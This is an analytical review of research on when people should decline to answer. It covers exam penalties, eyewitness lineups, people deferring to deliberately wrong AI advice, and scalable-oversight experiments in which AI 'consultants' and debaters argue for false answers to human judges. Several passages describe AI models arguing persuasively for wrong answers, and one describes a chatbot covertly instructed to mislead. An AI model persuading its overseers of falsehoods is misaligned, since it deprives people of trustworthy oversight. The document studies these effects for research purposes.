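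People with better discrimination lose fewer right answers when they withhold errors. A person who felt 100% sure of every right answer and 0% sure of every wrong one could withhold all the errors and keep all the right answers, whereas someone like Anna would gain no accuracy by withholding answers.

Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment tested this with 30 students. Some questions were deceptive, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.26 on these questions, compared with 0.90 on ordinary ones. The researchers also compiled a set of ordinary and very hard questions on which accuracy when students had to answer was about as low as on the deceptive ones.

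| | Forced accuracy | Accuracy when free to decline | Correct when free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive questions | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| Matched ordinary and hard questions | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% |

The students knew equally little about both sets, but the option to decline raised accuracy by 52 points on the ordinary questions and 9 points on the deceptive ones. They used much the same criterion for deciding whether to answer in both sets, so they did not realize that their confidence was misleading them on the deceptive questions.

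Even so, declining helped them. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they answered about 11 of the 30 deceptive questions and got nine wrong, whereas forced answering had produced about 26 errors. With a penalty of one shekel per error, they lost less money than if they had answered everything, though they would have done better to leave every question blank. Selective accuracy alone therefore understates the benefit of abstaining when errors are penalized.

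Individuals differed in the same way. Two students had about the same forced score, but one had roughly twice the other's discrimination and could reach far higher accuracy by declining some questions. Another student could have reached perfect accuracy by skipping the questions they didn't know, but was underconfident and withheld many correct answers under the ten-shekel penalty.

### Exam penalties and cautious people

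That last student illustrates the common objection that penalties for wrong answers reward boldness as well as knowledge. Exam boards have used such penalties for decades. The SAT, the American college admissions test, long gave one point for a right answer, took away a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. With five options, a blind guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points on average. The answer threshold is therefore 20%, and guessing never lowers a test-taker's expected score. Someone who is 50% sure and leaves the question blank gives up 0.375 points on average.

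In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) tested who skips questions, using 20 history questions from SAT practice tests. Without a penalty for wrong answers, every participant answered every question. With a quarter-point penalty, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. Baldiga then made everyone answer all 20 questions and estimate their chance of being right on each. Men and women did equally well and were equally confident. She also offered participants gambles with similar odds, and found that women's greater aversion to risk explained only part of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores.

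The evidence from real exams is mixed on whether penalties for wrong answers disadvantage women. Baldiga cites Tannenbaum's analysis of the autumn 2001 mathematics SAT, in which women skipped more questions than men, a difference that could account for up to 40% of the gender gap in scores. When Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entry exam, the gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among high performers. But in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, more than 500 Spanish undergraduates took a microeconomics exam with penalties on randomly chosen questions, and the penalties did not harm female students. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* also reports no disadvantage for women, in exams that gave credit for partial knowledge.

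So whether women as a group lose out seems to depend on the exam. It is harder to dispute that a penalty this small puts cautious people of either sex at a disadvantage, because that follows from the arithmetic. A larger penalty reverses the effect. At L = 9, someone who is 50% sure does better to leave the question blank. The objection is therefore strongest for tests in which an error harms nobody, and weaker for a pharmacist's licensing exam, where the examiners may want to know who guesses.

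A single score can't separate knowledge from willingness to guess. Surveys have the same problem. Baldiga cites work by Mondak and Anderson on political knowledge, in which 20% to 40% of the gap between men and women came from men giving uninformed answers where women marked "I don't know". If researchers collect forced answers and confidence ratings, as Baldiga and the Haifa researchers did, they can calculate how accurate each person would be at any criterion for answering and compare that with the criterion the person chose.

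### Eyewitnesses who may say "don't know"

A witness who picks the wrong person from a police lineup can send an innocent person to prison. In The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, Nathan Weber and Tim Perfect (2013) summarized two experiments on whether witnesses should have an explicit "don't know" option. In the first, 420 people watched a video of a crime and later saw a photograph of one person, who was either the offender or an innocent suspect. In the second, 439 people saw a lineup of six.

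In the first experiment, only 2% of witnesses who replied in their own words said they didn't know, compared with 19% of those who had a "don't know" button. The option made the remaining decisions more accurate in both experiments, and witnesses identified the guilty suspect just as often. The only drawback was that fewer witnesses in the lineup experiment correctly said the offender was absent. Weber and Perfect concluded that most of the witnesses who opted out would have answered wrongly.

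To raise accuracy with almost no downside, people would need very good discrimination, and later studies with more participants did not find it. Jalava, Smith and Mackovichova (2021), in *Providing witnesses with an option to say 'I'm not sure'*, repeated the single-photograph test with 2,003 online participants and 721 students. They gave some a clear view of the culprit and others a degraded one. Those with the degraded view opted out more often, which suggests that people had some sense of how weak their memory was. But the option did not make witnesses better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, or make their identifications more reliable. Witnesses given the option reported more confidence in their decisions, but this did not indicate greater accuracy.

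In a response to Weber and Perfect's article, Steve Charman and Jonathan Vallano reported that Charman's unpublished data supported the option, but they warned that most changes to lineups that reduce false identifications also reduce correct ones. *Testing a 'not sure' instruction to reduce the harmful impact* (Charman, 2025) later described a small pilot and two large studies. In the pilot, 47% of witnesses without the option picked someone from a lineup that did not contain the culprit, compared with 26% of those who had it. The large studies, with 2,137 and 2,097 participants, found no improvement in witnesses' ability to tell the culprit from innocent people.

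In the first of these large studies, witnesses to two of the four videos who picked someone from a lineup containing the culprit chose the culprit no more often than chance. This is a weakness because people can't usefully screen a memory they don't have. The second study still reached the same conclusion, and together with Jalava and colleagues it outweighs the earlier results. Charman still considers the option potentially useful because it made some witnesses more cautious without making their judgments worse. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the option can raise the criterion but doesn't improve monitoring.

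### When the candidate answer comes from someone else

None of these people had an adviser to supply a fluent answer. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, candidate answers come from the person's own memory, so failing to recall one is a sign of not knowing. Students who wrote answers from memory gave nearly three in ten of those answers a 0% chance of being right, so they often knew that they had nothing to offer. An AI that always names a car or a capital city removes that signal. The multiple-choice test is a little closer to having AI help, because it showed students possible answers, and their discrimination was lower there. But some of their guesses were right by luck, which by itself lowers discrimination, and the test did not recommend any of the five options.

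Koriat and Goldsmith cite two other findings that suggest how outside information might affect people's confidence in their answers. Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers before a quiz, which made those answers come to mind more easily and raised confidence in them whether they were right or wrong. Weingardt, Leonesio and Loftus found that misleading information after a crime could make witnesses confidently report three perpetrators when there had been two. Participants in these studies did not knowingly consult a source that answered their question and gave reasons.

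An adviser could also change the trade-off between accuracy and the number of correct answers. The students in Haifa could raise their accuracy only by withholding answers, so they nearly always lost some right ones. A good adviser can help a person give more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while a bad adviser may lead them to answer a question they would have done better to leave blank. Measuring either effect requires comparing answers to the same questions with and without advice. The no-AI groups in the 2026 experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues make this comparison possible.

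## Experiments on people who may decline while an AI advises them

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether AI advice changes people's willingness to decline to answer. They recruited 3,132 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay volunteers for short tasks. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, including Monica's car, Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Participants typed their answers and could decline any question. The researchers randomly chose which participants could also see an answer from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash, and never showed them the model's name.

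The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong. When asked about the pirate ship's figurehead, which is a sea monster or griffin, its answers included a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. From the second experiment on, participants saw one of three recorded answers to each question, drawn from a total of 18. The scoring was generous, accepting "a car" for Monica's Toyota, and "green", "brown" or "blue" for the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. One of the 18 recorded answers said the turtle was green, so the advice was right about once in 18 times under the study's scoring.

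### Abstention without money at stake

In Study 1a, 314 people took part, and those in the AI group could send any question to the model by pressing a button. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with AI. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment as Study 1b, with recorded answers and 310 new participants. This time, people without AI declined an average of 44% of the six questions, and people with AI declined 3%.

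Neither study paid for right answers or charged for wrong ones, so participants had no financial reason to decline rather than guess. The unaided group's many abstentions therefore reflect honesty, or a reluctance to invent an answer, more than financial calculation. The researchers then added financial incentives to test whether the effect would persist when errors cost participants money.

### Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones

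Studies 2 to 4 each had four groups, with or without AI and with or without money at stake. When money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents and declining earned nothing. In the earlier notation, L was 1 and c was 0, so participants should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure.

The three studies differed in a few details. Participants in Study 2 were told the payment rule once, at the start, and gave a confidence rating after every question. Those in Study 3 gave no ratings and saw the payment rule beside every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

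| Share of all questions | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined | 17.3% | 21.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Study 2: correct | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Study 3: declined | 31.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Study 3: correct | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Study 4: declined | 34.5% | 39.3% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| Study 4: correct | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

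Money had a small and uneven effect on abstention. In Study 2 it made no clear difference, with or without AI. In Study 3 it raised abstention by about 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. In Study 4 it raised abstention by about 6 points among people who saw AI answers, while the rise of about 5 points among people without AI could have been due to chance. The effect in Study 2 may have been weak because participants forgot a rule they had read only once. The confidence ratings may also have encouraged guessing, since people without AI declined far fewer questions in Study 2 than in any other study.

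Money had a more consistent effect on how people used the advice. In Study 2, participants asked for it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions without money and 4.9 with money. In Study 3, the averages were 5.3 and 4.5. With AI available, money also raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 points in all three studies. Without AI, money raised that share only in Study 2. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so some of these gains may come from using a search engine rather than from better judgment about the AI.

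Study 4 shows that advice can affect people even when they don't ask for it. Abstention rates were almost the same as in Study 3, with and without money at stake. Someone who copied every recorded AI answer would have got about 6% right, or 11% if they shortened an answer about white football shirts with blue trim to "white", which the scoring also accepted. People who saw the answers automatically and had no money at stake got 7.2% right, so their own knowledge seems to have added almost nothing, although the unaided group got 27.1% right on the same questions. Putting money at stake doubled the score to 14.3%. These participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so they must have rejected it more often.

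### The interaction that did not appear

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that money would raise abstention less when AI was available, because the temptation to use a ready-made answer would weaken the incentive. This difference in effect, called an interaction, was not statistically significant in any of the three studies (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78), and the researchers concluded that AI access and money acted largely independently.

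That conclusion is stronger than the data support. In Study 3, the estimated interaction was −2.8 percentage points (standard error 4.2), with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +5. Money raised abstention by 9 points in the unaided group, so the interval includes the possibility that AI advice halved the effect of money.

The answer also depends on whether we measure the change in percentage points or in proportions. In Study 3, paying for accuracy more than quadrupled abstention among people with AI, from 1.7% to 7.8%, but raised it by less than a third among people without AI. Proportionally, money had a larger effect when AI was available, the opposite of the prediction. For someone designing a workplace rule, the percentage points probably matter more. Paying for accuracy did not narrow the gap in abstention between people with and without AI, which was 30 points without the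 payment and 33 points with it.

### Selective accuracy and pay in Study 3

The share correct appears to be out of all six questions rather than only those a participant answered, so selective accuracy is the share correct divided by the share answered. If only answered questions counted, anyone who declined all six would have no score and would be missing from the analyses. Average abstention was near 40% in some groups, so several participants very likely declined all six. Yet the analyses include every participant in Studies 2 and 4 and all but one of the 843 in Study 3.

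For the two money groups in Study 3, the calculation looks like this:

| Study 3, money at stake | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 32.4% | 76.2% |
| Declined | 40.7% | 7.8% |
| Selective accuracy | 45% | 17% |
| Average pay per question | −0.55 cents | −6.0 cents |

The pay figures are the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers, multiplied by 10 cents, and assume that the researchers deducted losses in full. Over six questions, the average participant lost about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. In the groups with no money at stake, selective accuracy was 41% without AI and 11% with it.

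With AI access, people gave about 44 more wrong answers per 100 questions, while abstentions fell by 33 and right answers by 11. The drop in abstentions therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the added errors, and the drop in right answers accounts for the rest. These are net differences between two groups of people, and some individuals may have moved in the other direction. A study that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed the role of abstention.

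Both groups would have earned more by declining every question, which paid zero. People without AI earned close to zero because their selective accuracy of 45% was just below the 50% threshold. People with AI were far below the threshold.

The unaided participants were also fairly good at choosing what to decline. When a financial incentive in Study 3 led them to abstain on 9 more questions per 100, right answers fell by only about 1 per 100, a drop that could be due to chance. In Study 4, the extra abstentions did not reduce the number of right answers. These participants gave up far fewer right answers by abstaining than Koriat and Goldsmith's students did, perhaps because someone who has never seen a film usually knows that they are guessing.

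### Higher confidence or a lower standard

In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Money made people without AI somewhat more confident, raising their average from 29.6 to 37.7, but had no clear effect on people with AI, who averaged 75.9 without money and 73.5 with it.

If we read these ratings as percentages, the unaided group without money was close to calibrated on average, since its average confidence was 30% and 28% of its answers were correct. The AI group's average confidence was 76%, but only 10% of its answers were correct. Expected calibration error is at least the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy, so it was at least 0.66 in the AI group. The comparison is a little rough because someone who writes "I don't know" may not be sure what their confidence rating should refer to, but this matters little for the AI group, which almost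 never declined to answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings fit another explanation at least as well. The advice may have distorted people's estimates of whether they met their threshold without changing the threshold itself. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, a participant who feels 76% sure will answer under a 50% criterion without lowering it.

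The right fix depends on whether AI advice lowers the criterion or inflates confidence. Reminders and penalties could raise a lowered criterion, but people with inflated confidence will go on answering under quite heavy penalties because they believe they are right. The ratings in Study 2 could help separate the two explanations by showing how confident people were when they declined with and without AI. But people with AI declined fewer than 2% of questions, which leaves little to compare, and they gave their ratings after committing to an answer, which may raise confidence.

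The researchers also argue that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it, because financial incentives partly restored that willingness. The incentives did lead some people to reject the AI's advice, but the AI group's confidence stayed above 70 when wrong answers cost money, which suggests that many participants did not know there was anything to correct.

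The effect is unusually large for research on advice. In a 2006 review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate, even when averaging it with their own would have been more accurate. Here the AI group gave up right answers they could have reached alone. Across Studies 2 to 4 combined, without financial incentives, people got 27.5% of questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

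### Whether following the advice was unreasonable

The researchers made the advice wrong on purpose. With good advice, people might sensibly abstain less because they now have an answer worth giving. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the researchers conclude that the drop in abstention "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool".

This is true of the tool, but the participants could not have known how unreliable it was. They did not know which model they were using, and the researchers describe no feedback that would have shown its errors. Most people's experience of chatbots comes from better models. The paper's supplement shows how three well-known chatbots answered the same six questions in July 2026. By the study's scoring, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. A participant who assumed the chatbot was about as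 good as ChatGPT would have been right to answer at a 50% threshold. The experiments isolate deference to an AI of unknown quality, which may be a reasonable habit that fails badly in an unusual case.

These experiments can't show the net effect of a mostly reliable AI. Under Study 3's payment rule, someone who copied ChatGPT-5.5's six replies would have earned 50 cents for five right answers and lost 10 cents for the wrong answer about Monica's car. That is an average gain of 6.7 cents per question, compared with a loss of 0.55 cents for unaided participants. A different AI could therefore have turned a large loss into a large gain on the same questions, and abstention might still have fallen just as far. One reply per question is not enough to measure ChatGPT's accuracy, but these replies show how much the result depends on the choice of model.

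Abstaining can still be useful with a better model, though. If a wrong answer lost nine times what a right answer earned, the error about Monica's car would outweigh the five right answers, and a person who copied all six would do worse than someone who left everything blank. A person who declined only the car question would still gain from the other five. No experiment in the series tested this situation. The penalty was never larger than the reward, and the most anyone could lose was 60 cents. The most important gap in this evidence is whether people with a mostly reliable AI still notice the questions they should decline. The researchers also list the AI's reliability as an open question.

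### Advice that is right half the time

An earlier set of experiments comes closer to measuring a net effect, but it had no option to abstain. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and argue for the tempting wrong answer to others.

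In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI access solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

About half the advice was right, so the two figures for people with AI average about 51%, some 5 points above the unaided group. If people behaved the same way regardless of the AI's overall reliability, an AI would lower the average score if it was right on fewer than 36% of the puzzles and raise it above that level. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, about twice as much as it raised accuracy.

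Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, and the researchers classified all these cases as surrender. They therefore counted someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing the same as someone who pasted it in unread, although only the second fits their definition. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one many people would have thought of first, so some participants may have seen their own guess confirmed.

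The researchers scored every reply as right or wrong and did not study whether people would rather have declined, but their results suggest when declining might help. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they rejected its answer and gave a different wrong one in 7.1% of cases. That figure rose to 13.8% when they had only 30 seconds per puzzle, though it may include some people who ran out of time, which the researchers scored as an error. Under the same time limit, people rejected the chatbot's answer and got the puzzle right in only 6.2% of cases. Those who replaced one wrong answer with another doubted the AI but had no better answer, so an "I don't know" option would suit them well.

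The option to decline would help less when people believed the wrong answer. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. Overall, a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being correct, but ratings were no lower when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. A person who declined whenever they felt unsure would therefore not have declined more often when the chatbot was wrong.

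Some participants in that experiment also earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, lost nothing for a wrong one, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. This looks better than the result Marcoccia and colleagues got with money alone. Feedback is a plausible reason, because it let people discover that the chatbot made mistakes, but we can't tell from this experiment how much the money and the feedback each contributed, because the same people received both.

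Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and money with feedback raised accuracy on those puzzles too, from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group given money and feedback, compared with 12 in the control group. People tried harder with money and feedback, but there is no sign that wrong advice reduced their accuracy any less.

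Trust may partly explain who follows wrong advice. In the first experiment, participants who scored higher on a three-question trust scale consulted the chatbot more and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice. These are correlations, but they support trust as one of the explanations Marcoccia and colleagues left open.

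### Expert quiz teams with better advice

Skilled people behave quite differently when they have a strong motive to win and a fairly good AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed nine teams in two quiz tournaments and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AIs ran on now-old models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ranged in accuracy from 30% to 80%. Each match had two kinds of question, only one of which gave players a reason to stay silent.

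On a "toss-up", a moderator read a series of clues that became easier, and any human or AI could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer before the end lost 5 points and barred the whole team from the rest of the question. Staying silent lost no points directly, though the other team might answer first.

Counting only the 10 points gained for a right answer and the 5 lost for a wrong one, L is 0.5 and the answer threshold is 33%. The real threshold is harder to calculate because a right answer also gave the team a chance at bonus questions, which lowers the threshold, while a wrong one lost the team the chance to answer after an easier clue, which raises it. Humans were wrong on 20.0% of their interruptions and AIs on 29.4%.

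Players could also mute an AI teammate on toss-ups for the rest of a game. One team did so after an AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Muting forces an AI to abstain on every later toss-up, including those it would get right. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and that these teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The main mistake was waiting too long. In 73% of cases, the best moment to mute had already passed. The estimates depend on guessing what would have happened otherwise, but they suggest that people can decide fairly well when an AI should be silent if they see its errors and bear the consequences.

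The "bonus" questions were more like the film experiments, because players saw AI answers before giving their final one. Each question had three parts, worth 10 points apiece. The human team agreed on a first guess without help, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and gave a final answer. The rules list no penalty for a wrong answer, so teams had no reason to leave a part blank. This half of the game therefore amounted to forced answering, and it can't show whether AI advice makes people abstain less.

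In this study, the humans' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, and the final answers, given after AI advice, were right 81.7% of the time. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and a team that always knew which of its two AIs to trust would have been right 77.6% of the time. In the published version, Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.5% of opportunities and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.7%. The rate of failing to adopt a right answer rose to 60.7% when one of the AIs agreed with the humans' wrong first guess.

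Several features may have protected these teams from the deference seen in the film experiments. They knew more about the subject, discussed their answers and saw how often each AI was right. They also settled on a guess before seeing any advice, whereas participants in Study 4 of the film experiments saw the question and the AI's answer together. The tournament did not randomly vary any of these features, so it can't show which helped. The AIs' stated confidence probably didn't help, because when humans and AIs disagreed, picking an answer by the AI's confidence score worked little better than chance.

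When the players had no first guess or little confidence in it, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI answer in 96.3% of cases. This resembles the near-disappearance of "I don't know" among Marcoccia and colleagues' participants. But here the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases and wrong answers carried no penalty, so adopting its answer was sensible. If declining had carried no penalty either, adopting the AI's answer would have remained sensible, on average, until the penalty for a wrong answer reached about 2.8 times the reward for a right one. Beyond that point, the teams would have needed to identify the AI answers most likely to be wrong and decline those questions, which the bonus rules did not require.

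## Oversight experiments: judges who weigh the arguments of unreliable experts

The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournament could often use their own knowledge to check an AI's answer. AI safety researchers study a harder case, in which the judge knows much less than the system and can't check its claims directly. They call this the problem of scalable oversight. It also arises in training, because developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of answers. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds right, the training rewards models for sounding truthful.

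Researchers choose questions with known answers, give experts information that the judge lacks, and count how often the judge finds the right answer. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, assuming that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy is a harsher test than ordinary use of an AI, because a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than chance.

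### Debates about stories the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the experts could read and the judge could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The experts could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine so nobody could invent evidence. The judge could question the experts and decided when to end the session. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both experts and judges. In some sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts, but the judges were always human.

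The researchers collected 413 sessions:

| | Sessions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

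One weakness of the comparison is that participants had more practice with debate, because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection. After the researchers adjusted for who was judging, the difference was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.049).

The AI results are now mainly of historical interest. Judges did about equally well in AI debate and AI consultancy, largely because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Human consultants produced the opposite pattern, and a more persuasive model could easily do the same.

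### Stating a probability instead of abstaining

Michael and colleagues' judges did not simply pick an answer. They gave each answer a probability, and their score depended on *p*, the probability they gave to the right one when the session ended:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued the session

The best possible score is zero. Without the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who ends 95% confident in an answer scores −0.07 if it is right and −4.32 if it is wrong. At 99%, the scores are −0.01 and −6.64. At 50%, the score is −1 whichever answer is right, so a judge could in effect abstain by ending near 50%.

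This differs from leaving a blank under the rules in earlier sections, where a judge whose confidence is below the answer threshold does better to decline. Here, a calibrated judge who is 60% sure expects to score −0.97, slightly better than the −1 for claiming to know nothing. Judges therefore have a reason to report exactly how uncertain they are, and a supervisor can decide afterwards which judgments are too uncertain to use.

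The penalty of 0.05 was meant to stop judges from prolonging a session until the experts had revealed most of the story. It was small enough that a judge who was 90% sure would still gain from another round that raised their confidence to 92%. Yet 25% of the debates that judges got wrong ended after a single round, and 8% ended as soon as the judge had switched sides, which gave the experts no chance to respond to the judge's new reasoning. The researchers suspect that the effort of judging another round, which the scoring rule did not account for, also discouraged judges from continuing.

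Only human debate produced an average score better than −1. In the other three settings, judges were right 74% to 80% of the time, but the average judge would have scored higher by stating 50% at the start and leaving.

Overconfidence mostly explains the low scores of judges in human consultancy. If they had said "74%" every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. They actually averaged −1.24, and the penalty accounts for at most 0.20 of the difference. Confident errors account for most of the rest, since one wrong answer at 99% loses more points than six sessions that end at 50%.

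Even in human debate, judges who said "84%" every time would have averaged about −0.77 after the charge, better than the actual −0.89, though they could not have known in advance to choose 84%. A constant 84% would also have left a supervisor unable to tell which judgments to discard, as with Anna's constant 60%.

### When 95% confidence is not enough

Suppose the supervisor of the human debates accepts only judgments made with at least 95% confidence. Michael and colleagues found that these were right 88% of the time. If an error costs nine times what a right answer earns, the average score per accepted answer is

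0.88 − 9 × 0.12 = −0.20

Accepting every judgment would be worse, at 0.84 − 9 × 0.16 = −0.60 points per answer. The strict cut-off removes two-thirds of that loss, but declining every question would still be better. A judge who believed the stated 95% would expect to gain 0.50 points per answer and would see no reason to decline.

At 88% accuracy, answering is better than abstaining only if one error cancels out fewer than about 7.3 right answers. The 88% is uncertain, because the margin of error would have been about five points either way even if all 154 judgments had met the 95% standard. The true accuracy could therefore be slightly above the 90% needed to break even, but it is much less likely to be as high as the judges thought.

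Judges were overconfident in the 90–100% range in all four settings. Below 90%, they were underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy. In human debate, a high confidence cut-off for selective answering therefore excluded some good answers and still let too many errors through.

Choosing better judges may help more than choosing questions. The top half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged, and the best two made no mistakes in 36 debates between them. But picking the best judges by their results exaggerates their skill, because some will also have been lucky. A supervisor would need to select judges on one set of debates and test them on another.

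### Debate judges who doubted too much

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with stronger AI experts. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions from the same collection of stories. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy.

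The judges were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. Those in debate were underconfident, unlike the most confident judges in the earlier study. The confidence scale may partly explain the difference, because it stopped at 95% and so ruled out the near-certain claims that are most harmful when wrong. Khan and colleagues had also trained 30 candidates and kept the 21 whose judgments agreed best with one another and who gave the best explanations.

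They then tested what would happen if a supervisor rejected doubtful judgments. Some of their debates were "static", meaning that the judge read a finished transcript without asking questions. When the researchers rejected every static-debate judgment made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. For 100 questions, this gives roughly the following results:

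| | Accept every judgment | Reject those below 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 61 |
| Wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Declined | 0 | 35 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 76 | 57 |
| Score if an error costs 9 | −20 | 26 |

The supervisor avoids eight errors but loses 27 right answers. The rejected judgments were therefore right about 77% of the time, although the judges were less than 75% confident in each. Rejecting them is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

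At a penalty of nine, declining to answer turns an average loss into a gain, but it did not do so for the most confident judgments in the study by Michael and colleagues. The result is less certain than 953 judgments might suggest, because they cover only 47 questions, each judged by several people. Still, debate outperformed consultancy at every cut-off the researchers tried.

A supervisor with more judges could also pool their opinions. Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that different judges gave to each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. This raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, with six judges reaching 98%. At 98%, answering all 100 questions would score 80 points under the nine-to-one penalty, compared with 26 for a single judge who declines 35, but it would require six times as much judging. Consulting extra judges only about the 35 doubtful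 questions might reduce the work, but Khan and colleagues did not test this.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Readers of an unfamiliar story have little reason to favour either answer at first. In Michael and colleagues' sessions, 91% of judges started with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) examined COVID-19, a topic on which people had strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, who were asked whether specific claims about it were true. GPT-4o supplied the arguments in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

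Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy was most harmful when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Judges ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of 140 such sessions.

Debate also led to better calibration, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335.

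Consultancy judges would have had better Brier scores if they had reported complete ignorance every time. Debate judges scored only slightly better than complete ignorance would have, and always saying "70%" would have given them a score of about 0.21. Unlike the expected calibration error, the Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so these figures suggest that the judges' confidence was a poor guide to which answers to decline.

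Judges were overconfident in both set-ups, especially when their confidence was above 80%. A judge who answered only when 90% sure would therefore fall short of the 90% accuracy needed to break even if each error cancels out nine right answers. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points after a consultancy and by 9.9 after a debate.

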